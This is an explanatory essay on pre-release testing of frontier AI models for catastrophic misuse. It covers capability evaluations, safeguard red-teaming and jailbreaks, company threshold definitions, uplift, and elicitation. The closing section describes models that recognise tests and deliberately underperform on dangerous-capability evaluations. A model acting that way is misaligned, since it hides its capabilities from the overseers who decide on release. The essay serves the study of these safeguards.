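# Red-teaming and safety research as conditions for releasing AI models that could enable catastrophic misuse

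## The two questions asked before release

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before releasing it. Some tests look for ordinary faults such as bias or misinformation. Others concern catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) describes that scale as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same figures but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. For example, a small group might make and spread a biological weapon after a model helped its members with the steps they could not manage alone.

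Before selling access to a finished model, a developer has to answer two questions about catastrophic misuse. The capability question is whether the model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe without safeguards. The safeguard question is whether it could still do so with its safeguards on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating dangerous capabilities to find out whether safeguards are necessary, and having a friendly team attack the safeguards to find out whether they are sufficient.

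Anthropic based its release rule on the same two questions. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, the stated levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones.

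OpenAI addresses the two questions in separate reports. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or first asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which describes how the planned release could lead to severe harm, what safeguards are in place, how well they work and what risk remains. The committee makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

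A yes to the capability question changes what the developer has to prove, but does not by itself stop a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

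### Why one answer does not give the other

What a model is able to do and how well its safeguards hold can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Skilled attackers cannot get past the safeguards | Skilled attackers can get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not substantially help cause a catastrophe | Release is acceptable on this count, and the safeguards add little | Release is still acceptable on this count, because attackers gain little by getting through |
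| The model could substantially help cause a catastrophe | Release through the developer's own product may be acceptable, but a thief could still strip the safeguards away | Release would give attackers the dangerous help |

A weak model needs no strong safeguards. Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2, its model at the time, was weak in this sense. Claude 2 could sometimes give information about weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to present a significant risk of catastrophe. Somebody who tricked it into answering gained little. (Strictly speaking, the answers are linked in one direction: if a model could not help even with its safeguards off, it cannot help with them on, and nobody needs to run the other test. Only for a dangerous model is the safeguard question open.)

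A dangerous model that refuses every dangerous request would seem harmless to its customers, but a thief who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could train it further until it no longer refused. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it had the relevant abilities either immediately or after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly remove the trained-in refusals for less than that, so refusals were likely to be irrelevant to whether a model counted as dangerous. The policy also separated the risk of letting people use a model from the risk of possessing one. It addressed the first with safeguards for release and the second with security against theft.

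Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still separates the two questions. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the biological and chemical scenarios then at issue involve large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that such access is more likely to come from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. This reasoning seems fair for a company that keeps its weights private, but it would not apply to one that publishes them, because people could then get the weights without stealing them.

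### Testing the model with nothing held back

The capability question is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. This difference is called uplift. For example, a hundred people with some scientific training might attempt a harmless stand-in for a weapons project. If five succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and fifteen succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If fifteen succeed either way, there is no uplift, even if the model's answers look alarming.

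A capability evaluation tests what a model can do with its safeguards removed. It may be as simple as a set of exam questions or as laborious as a trial with human participants. Developers usually run it on a helpful-only model, a version they have trained to answer every request. If the ordinary version declines a question about weapons, the evaluator learns that the refusal training worked, but not what the model could have answered. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such refusals can cause false negatives, in which a dangerous model appears less capable than it is.

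OpenAI also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it has no natural end point. OpenAI treats each round's result as a lower bound on what the model may later turn out to do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

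### Testing the product as sold

For the safeguard question, by contrast, evaluators want every protection a customer would encounter switched on. In a modern product, these go well beyond the model's own refusals. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for its stronger safeguards, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for finding and closing gaps quickly.

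The real-time filters are classifier guards, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they classify as dangerous. They should block a request for help with a chemical weapon but allow a chemistry student's homework question. In Anthropic's design, the output guard updates its score as the answer is being written, so it can stop the answer partway through.

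A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's defences and obtains help the model would otherwise withhold. In safeguard red-teaming, skilled people conduct an organised search for jailbreaks and other gaps on the developer's behalf. A team testing for biological misuse might include specialists in biological weapons, who can judge whether an alarming answer would actually be useful, and people who are good at getting round a model's defences. In 2023, Anthropic required such a team for any model that crossed its threshold, and specified that the team should test for harm under realistic circumstances, with refusal training and misuse detection in place.

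Running this test on the helpful-only model would be pointless because it has no safeguards to get past. Running it on the main model without its classifier guards would make the product look less secure than it is, since the guards would stop some attacks that get past the model. A result also applies only to the product that the team attacked. If the developer later lets customers train the model further on their own data, it is selling a different product. Under its framework, OpenAI treats such a change as a new case when the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

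Shah and colleagues observe that in both tests the developer tries to misuse its own system, without doing real harm, to see how far it gets. Running the test without safeguards measures what the model is able to do, while adding them measures how well they prevent misuse.

This may be part of why people have used the word "red-teaming" for both. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the term's formal use to the US military in the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security adopted the term later, and it is now widely used in AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it broadly as methodically probing a system the way an adversary would, and describes its relation to evaluation as still unsettled. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming at Microsoft as imitating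 real attacks on a whole system, which goes beyond benchmarking the model alone. Among practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), those at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk manager described testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content.

Developers' own documents also use the term in both senses. Anthropic's 2023 policy used "frontier red teaming" for the work that showed how much Claude 2 knew, and "red-teaming" for the attack on a finished product. OpenAI lists red-teaming by human experts among its ways of checking a capability result. A reader who sees that a company "red-teamed" a model for biological risk cannot tell whether the safeguards were on, which changes what the result means. Here "red-teaming" means an attempt to get dangerous help through working safeguards. A test with the safeguards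 off is a capability evaluation, even when the same experts carry it out.

### Where safety levels came from

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea of such a policy to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. ARC Evals also gave what Anthropic called substantial advice on the text.

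Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018, and required nothing. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3, the first level aimed at catastrophic misuse, added expert red-teaming before release and protection against theft by criminals and terrorists. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any model that needed ASL-3.

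The analogy is loose, as Anthropic itself said. Even the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist and that people have studied, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built, so the company would have to write the rules as it went along. A difference that matters more for release is that laboratories do not offer their pathogens to the public. Biosafety rules are therefore much more useful for containing something dangerous than for selling supervised access to it, and the safeguard question arises when access is sold.

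Anthropic has since changed what the levels mean. In 2023, "ASL-3" referred both to models and to the precautions they required. From October 2024, it referred only to the precautions. The 2026 policy still uses the term for protections already in place, but no longer sets out future levels as lists of controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

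OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to test models for the capability to cause harm and to add security and release safeguards if it finds that capability. Frameworks like these have served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

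The rules for release are still changing. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was evaluating both models and safeguards at the stages of research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They left open how anyone would enforce this.

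### A result, and research not yet done

The 2023 policy stood out for the kind of proof it called for. That July, Anthropic and other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. By Anthropic's account, these overlapped substantially with its ASL-2 measures, such as publishing a description of each model's abilities and limits and giving users a way to report dangerous outputs. A company can keep such commitments by doing the work, whatever it finds. For higher levels, Anthropic said it might have to show a "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks during red-teaming", rather than merely commit to red-teaming. A developer that promised only to test can release a product without breaking its promise even if the red team gets dangerous help out of it, but a commitment to the result would rule out that release.

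Requiring that a red team be unable to cause harm with a model is stricter than requiring a promise to test it. But Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that if the developer's own testers cannot cause harm, outsiders cannot either, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. How much the red team's result proves depends on how closely the testers match the attackers in skill and persistence.

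Anthropic also wrote that a higher level might require research or technical breakthroughs before anyone could give affirmative evidence of a model's safety, meaning positive grounds to think it safe rather than just an absence of bad signs in testing. It added that such evidence was generally not possible at the time. This is an unusual condition for a company to place on its own product, because a breakthrough can't be scheduled the way red-teaming can, and a finished model might have to wait for an unknown time. Anthropic coupled the condition with a promise to pause. For models at the Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard, which it had not yet done in April 2025.

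## What a catastrophic-misuse threshold says

Companies define their capability thresholds in a sentence or two of ordinary English, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A full definition has four parts: the harm, the actor (the person or group the model would help), the baseline (what that actor could use instead) and the size of the increase that counts. Changing any one of them can change whether the same model crosses the threshold. As an invented example, suppose science graduates attempt a harmless stand-in for a weapons project, and 5% succeed with the tools of 2021, 8% with the tools of 2023, 14% with everything now freely available, and 15% with the new model. The model's uplift is then ten, seven or one percentage points, depending on the baseline. If the threshold requires an increase of at least ten points, the model crosses it only on the 2021 baseline.

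If the participants are experienced specialists instead of graduates, and 60% of them succeed with or without the model, there is no uplift and the model does not cross the threshold. Even a very large uplift is little evidence of potential for catastrophic misuse if the stand-in represents a poison that could kill dozens of people rather than a disease that could kill thousands.

### The published wordings

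The table divides the main misuse thresholds into these four parts, using the companies' own words where they are short enough. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's 2023 policy, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 from the version it adopted in May 2025, and CB-1 and CB-2 from the version it put into effect in July 2026, though the policy itself does not label those two. High and Critical come from OpenAI's 2025 framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and STEM for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

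| Threshold | Harm | Actor | Baseline | Increase that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 (2023), misuse part | "deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | Anyone, with "non-state attackers" expected first | "search engines and textbooks", leaving out other advanced AI | "substantially increase the risk", including by "lowering costs" |
| CBRN-3 (2025) | "CBRN weapons", with no minimum scale | People with "basic STEM backgrounds", funding and up to a year | "2023-level online resources" | "significantly assist" |
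| CBRN-4 (2025) | CBRN weapons, for example of novel design | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | None stated | "substantially uplift" |
| CB-1 (2026) | Chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | None stated | "significantly help" |
| CB-2 (2026) | Novel weapons, with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | "a well-resourced team" | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
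| High, biology and chemistry | "known biological or chemical threats" | "novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat | "an expert", or nobody | None stated | Enables the expert, or completes the work "without human intervention" |
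| High, cyber | Attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or on flaws that matter in practice | None named | "existing bottlenecks" | Removes them through automation |
| Critical, cyber | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets | None named | None stated | Does this unaided, or from "a high level desired goal" |

Anthropic has changed the harm specified in its threshold more than once. In 2023 it meant thousands of deaths or more. CBRN-3 had no minimum scale, so read literally it covered help with a crude chemical device that injured a few people. CB-1 restored the catastrophic scale, but without a figure, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms from advanced AI, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, which is a far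 higher bar than thousands of deaths. That meaning probably does not apply to CB-1, because Anthropic still pairs CB-1 with the ASL-3 protections it required for CBRN-3, but the text leaves this uncertain.

OpenAI has kept its figure. In 2025 it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers it tracks most closely, reasoning that the necessary expertise is classified, that the materials are hard to get, and that it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Both companies handle legal definitions in separate documents, so "catastrophic" can mean something different in a company's legal filing than in its release policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for its legal duties, warns that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic deals with California's definition in a compliance document.

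The two companies mostly agree on the actor, and both begin with people who have some technical training but no special expertise. Anthropic's reason in 2025 was that helping such people could greatly increase the number able to do this sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

Anthropic has changed which attackers its higher threshold focuses on. CBRN-4, the earlier threshold, concerned state weapons programmes. A model crossed it if it could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state team. CB-2, its replacement, concerns a team with, for instance, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, and a model crosses CB-2 if the team could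 use it in place of that specialist. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The newer wording is easier to picture because it identifies the kind of person the attacker lacks.

The size of the increase is the vaguest part of these definitions. None of them gives a number for "significantly", "substantially" or "meaningful". Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific level for CBRN-3. It kept a confidential list of particular abilities that would trigger stronger protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Secrecy is sensible here because attackers could learn from a public list which kinds of help are worth seeking, but it also means that outsiders could not check part of the working threshold.

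The choice between "and" and "or" can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. In the summary of its 2025 policy, Anthropic described CBRN-3 as helping people create or obtain such weapons *and* deploy them, but the policy's appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". CB-1 uses "and", like the summary. A model that is very useful for production and useless for everything else crosses CBRN-3 under the appendix's wording but perhaps not under the summary's.

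OpenAI's cyber thresholds, by contrast, name no actor and mostly describe what the model can do by itself, so an evaluator can test the model against a target without recruiting human volunteers. The drawback is that the definition does not distinguish between a criminal gang with no skilled hackers and an intelligence agency that already employs hundreds, although the gang gains much more from such a model. OpenAI's later restatement in *Path to Astra* is also looser, referring to flaws in many well-protected systems, whereas the original framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in critical ones. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience.

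Anthropic's 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing, because it was unclear where to set a threshold or which safeguards would be right, and because defenders might use similar capabilities.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance and protections, while continuing to apply some protections before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

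### The versions in force at the end of 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be its latest. Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described preliminary evidence that Astra might already have reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, still under version 2.

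By the start of December, OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite that Constantin reported in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. The old labels also remained in use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical on 5 November and its predecessor High. So in practice, the OpenAI wordings in the table still applied.

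OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, proposes a different kind of threshold. All developers would share a set of capability thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A threshold of this kind does not specify a harm, an actor or a baseline.

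That would make companies easier to compare, but perplexity alone is a poor guide to misuse. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one developer had removed most texts about dangerous diseases from the training data. OpenAI seems to have had another danger in mind, since it wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to centre on how well people can monitor a model.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

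All the thresholds in the table are levels of ability. A risk threshold would instead be a limit on expected harm, for example a number of deaths per year that a developer or a society is prepared to accept. For one kind of attack, the harm a model adds each year is roughly

added harm = N × q × Δp × D

where N is the number of groups that seriously attempt the attack in a year, q is the share of them that get dangerous help from the model, Δp is the uplift in their chance of success, and D is the number of deaths if they succeed. (This treats the attempts as separate and assumes that the model does not tempt more people to try.)

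Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack each year, all of them get help from the model, the help raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, and each successful attack kills 50,000 people. The model then adds 20 × 1 × 0.002 × 50,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that keep the help from 95% of the groups reduce this to 100. With the same safeguards and only two groups, the figure is 10. The model's ability is the same in all three cases, so it is on the same side of a capability threshold in each. Under a risk threshold of 50 expected deaths a year, the developer could release it only in the third case.

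Expected harm is what matters in the end, but developers did not write their rules in those terms. The main reason seems to be that they could not measure it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged basic disagreements at every stage, including how large the risk already was and how large an increase would be meaningful.

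A developer can estimate the uplift by experiment, though with difficulty, and can learn something about q by attacking its own safeguards. The number of groups that will try depends on intentions that people hide, so the developer has to guess it. If the guess is off by a factor of ten, the formula's result will be too, and nobody can show the error in advance. The number of deaths is also hard to bound. Anthropic noted in 2023 that the worst catastrophes could be much worse than the thousands of deaths it used as a marker.

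Another reason is that a developer has to start work on safeguards before it knows how well they will perform, and it cannot calculate the remaining risk until it knows this. It can forecast the model's ability much earlier. OpenAI, for example, starts on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal decision.

Risk still affects the choice of threshold. Under Anthropic's 2023 method, staff would first describe who might attempt what kind of attack, how likely it was and how bad it would be. They would then work out which abilities would make the danger unacceptable, and which test results would reveal those abilities. Somebody therefore has to decide how much danger is unacceptable, but that decision appears in the policy as a description of abilities.

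Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved some way towards judging risk directly, though without setting a numerical limit. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires it to publish reports that assess the absolute risk left after its protections and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Google DeepMind explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

Confusing the two kinds of threshold can make a policy change look larger than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. But in the 2025 framework, "High" describes what a model is able to do. A High model with effective safeguards may carry little risk, so at least part of the reported change was a change in terminology.

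### Experts only, or faster only

A model could help experts make a known weapon more reliably without meeting any of these definitions. For example, a model might be no use to a science graduate but save a trained weapons scientist from several serious mistakes. It would not cross CB-1 or OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which cover only help to people with basic training. It would cross Critical only if it enabled the scientist to develop something novel and highly dangerous, or could do the whole job itself. It would cross CB-2 only if it could replace a leading specialist in work on a novel weapon.

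Anthropic's earlier wordings left a smaller gap. CBRN-4 covered a substantial acceleration of existing processes, at least for state programmes, and the 2023 definition covered anyone if the risk rose enough. The gap may be tolerable, because experts are few, which keeps N small, and many of them could succeed unaided, which keeps Δp small. But a group that already has such an expert is more likely than most to succeed, and a trial with novices would not show that the model had helped it.

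A model might also save attackers time without making anything newly possible. This could count in 2023, when Anthropic included lower costs among the ways a model might raise risk. For CBRN-3, Anthropic imagined an attacker with up to a year to work. Read literally, this means there is no uplift if a graduate would need eleven months alone and three with the model, because the graduate would succeed within the year either way. If the graduate would need fourteen months alone, the same model would provide uplift, because the graduate could finish within the year only by using it.

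A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it enables novices to create a threat, compared with unlimited use of older tools, so speed alone would probably not be enough. Speed alone could be enough in cyber, where a model meets the threshold by removing bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks. OpenAI also considers cost when it chooses which dangers to track. One of its tests is whether somebody could already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI.

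The cyber wording seems to describe the risk more accurately. A group that needs three months can make several attempts in a year, and the police have less time to notice each one. A definition based only on whether the attacker eventually succeeds will understate the danger from a model that mainly speeds up attacks.

### When a similar model is already available

The threshold is hardest to apply to a new model that only matches the capabilities of an open model, whose weights anybody can already download. Whether the new model counts as dangerous depends on the baseline it is compared with, and the companies have not settled on one.

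Part of the question is whether the baseline should move with time. If each of ten successive models raises graduates' success rate by two percentage points over the one before, no single release looks significant compared with its predecessor, even though the total increase is twenty points. Fixing the baseline at a particular year avoids this problem. Anthropic chose 2023 to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating, but conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Volunteers in 2026 cannot unlearn what they have learned from newer tools, and they cannot search the internet as it was in 2023.

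The other part is whether the baseline includes rivals' models. In 2023, Anthropic excluded them. It would let a model move to a lower safety level if the world's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' language models had made that information easier to find. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make one from its own acceptable.

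There is a good argument for this rule. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. If either model were withdrawn, attackers would still have the other, so each company can truthfully claim to have added no danger, even though together they created all of it. If every developer measures the danger of its own model against what the others offer, the total can rise without anyone being responsible for it.

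The opposing argument is that only added risk counts. If an attacker can already download a model that gives the same help and refuses nothing, stronger safeguards on a second model protect nobody and inconvenience biologists with legitimate uses for it. By 2025 Anthropic had accepted a version of this argument. It wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

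OpenAI made a similar allowance that year. It may adjust its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released something similar. That is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but it leaves out the conditions.

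Anthropic now uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic relies on this argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

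These allowances mostly don't change the thresholds. OpenAI still compares novices who have its model with novices who have the tools of 2021, so a model that only matches a free one from 2026 can still reach High. The company considers the rival's model afterwards, when it decides how strong its safeguards need to be. CB-2 is a partial exception, since its baseline includes AI models up to 2023. Keeping the two decisions separate seems right. Otherwise a dangerous model could drop below the threshold because another company had been careless, even though the model was no less capable.

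The added-risk argument is strongest when the other model is open, when it gives equally good help after a determined effort to bring out its abilities, and when attackers have the skill and computers to run it. The argument is much weaker when the other model is a rival's hosted product. The rival can fix a faulty safeguard the next day or withdraw the product, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

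## Measuring whether a model can help cause a catastrophe

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might attempt what kind of attack and how. They then identify what stops such people today, which ability in an AI model would remove that obstacle, and what they could safely measure as a sign of that ability. They rely on indirect signs because nobody can stage a real attack to test a model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of where and how a model could help.

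According to Guerra, someone who gets information from a model for a biological attack still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at any stage. How much a model's help matters therefore depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained group has a 50% chance of drawing up a workable plan, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. A model that makes the planning certain to succeed raises this to 2%, while one that raises the chance of doing the laboratory work to 50% raises it to 5%. An evaluator who tests only planning, because it is easy to test, would miss the larger increase in risk.

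Much of the debate about biological misuse is over which stage holds people back. A common answer is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory and cannot easily get from a text. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists risk relying on this barrier too much, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a test of how well beginners learn basic techniques comes close to measuring the skills needed for misuse.

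Once evaluators have picked an ability, they look for a harmless task that requires it. For example, making a harmless virus requires many of the same skills as making a dangerous one. The substitute can mislead evaluators if it is easier than the real task, or if it leaves out a stage at which most attackers would fail.

### Question sets, expert probing and agent tasks

Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed staff to test in stages, for example by starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well.

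SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, developed the best-known question set for biological misuse, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, roughly as well as teams of top virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's format, which partly explains the experts' low marks. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

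A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. A model that knows much less than an expert probably can't replace one, so for some years developers could use low scores to help rule out danger. But models now beat experts on most of these tests, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask the model or could carry out its instructions.

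Expert probing is less rigid. Specialists question the model for hours, follow up on interesting answers and judge whether the help would be useful in practice. They may find a danger that nobody thought to write a question about. But an expert notices when an answer is wrong and asks a better question, which a beginner might not do, so probing may overstate how much the model would help a beginner. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how far the same expert would have got with a search engine.

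In an agent task, the model works by itself with files, software and other tools. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 such tasks, built from the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. The model receives everything the scientists knew at the time and has to decide what to do next. Evaluators then mark its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. This is a preprint from a start-up, with one run per task, so small differences between models mean little. But the results suggest that even the models of September 2026 are much weaker at choosing the next experiment than at answering questions about virology.

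OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that many older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

A controlled trial with people comes last because it takes longest, though it does not always cost the most. METR puts the cost of the large laboratory trial at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Evaluators can rerun a question set on each new model for very little money, but they lose most of that advantage if models become too capable for the questions within months.

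### Elicitation

A test score depends on how hard the evaluator tries as well as on the model. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, an evaluator who tries once will probably record a failure. An attacker who tries 20 times and can recognise a good answer has an 88% chance of getting at least one. Better instructions, access to software or further training on similar tasks can make an even larger difference.

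Reilly and colleagues found that their agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. Without the hints, an evaluator would have recorded that knowledge as missing.

This is why a poor testing effort gives false comfort. A dangerous model can get the same low score as a harmless one. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a generative model can do, and that it should therefore test with methods close to the best it had. If it discovered that a model already on sale could pass the dangerous-capability tests, it planned to stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

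Even a very good test shows only what people can get a model to do at the time. METR notes that outsiders may take months to develop tools and techniques that make a released model more useful. It is therefore sensible to leave a margin between the model's score and the threshold.

### When a model recognises the test

More effort may not help if the model's answers depend on whether it detects signs of a test. Test questions often look artificial because they lack the clutter of real work, and several in a row may concern the same dangerous subject. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more advanced model with aims its developers did not intend might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities under some kinds of testing.

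A model can score badly on dangerous subjects and normally on others without having any aims of its own. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could do this when somebody instructed them to. Their experiment did not show that a model would do it unprompted.

A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests, can still deliberately give wrong answers. To address this, developers can make the test look more like ordinary use, or compare the model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They can also train the model on correct answers to similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than the training should have taught it. This last method may be the best, but it requires correct answers, which are scarce for the hardest tasks.

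Test awareness mostly weakens low scores as evidence, and developers rely on low scores when they say a model is safe to release without stronger safeguards. A high score remains good evidence of ability, because a model cannot score well by pretending unless the answers have leaked.

### The 2023 safety buffer

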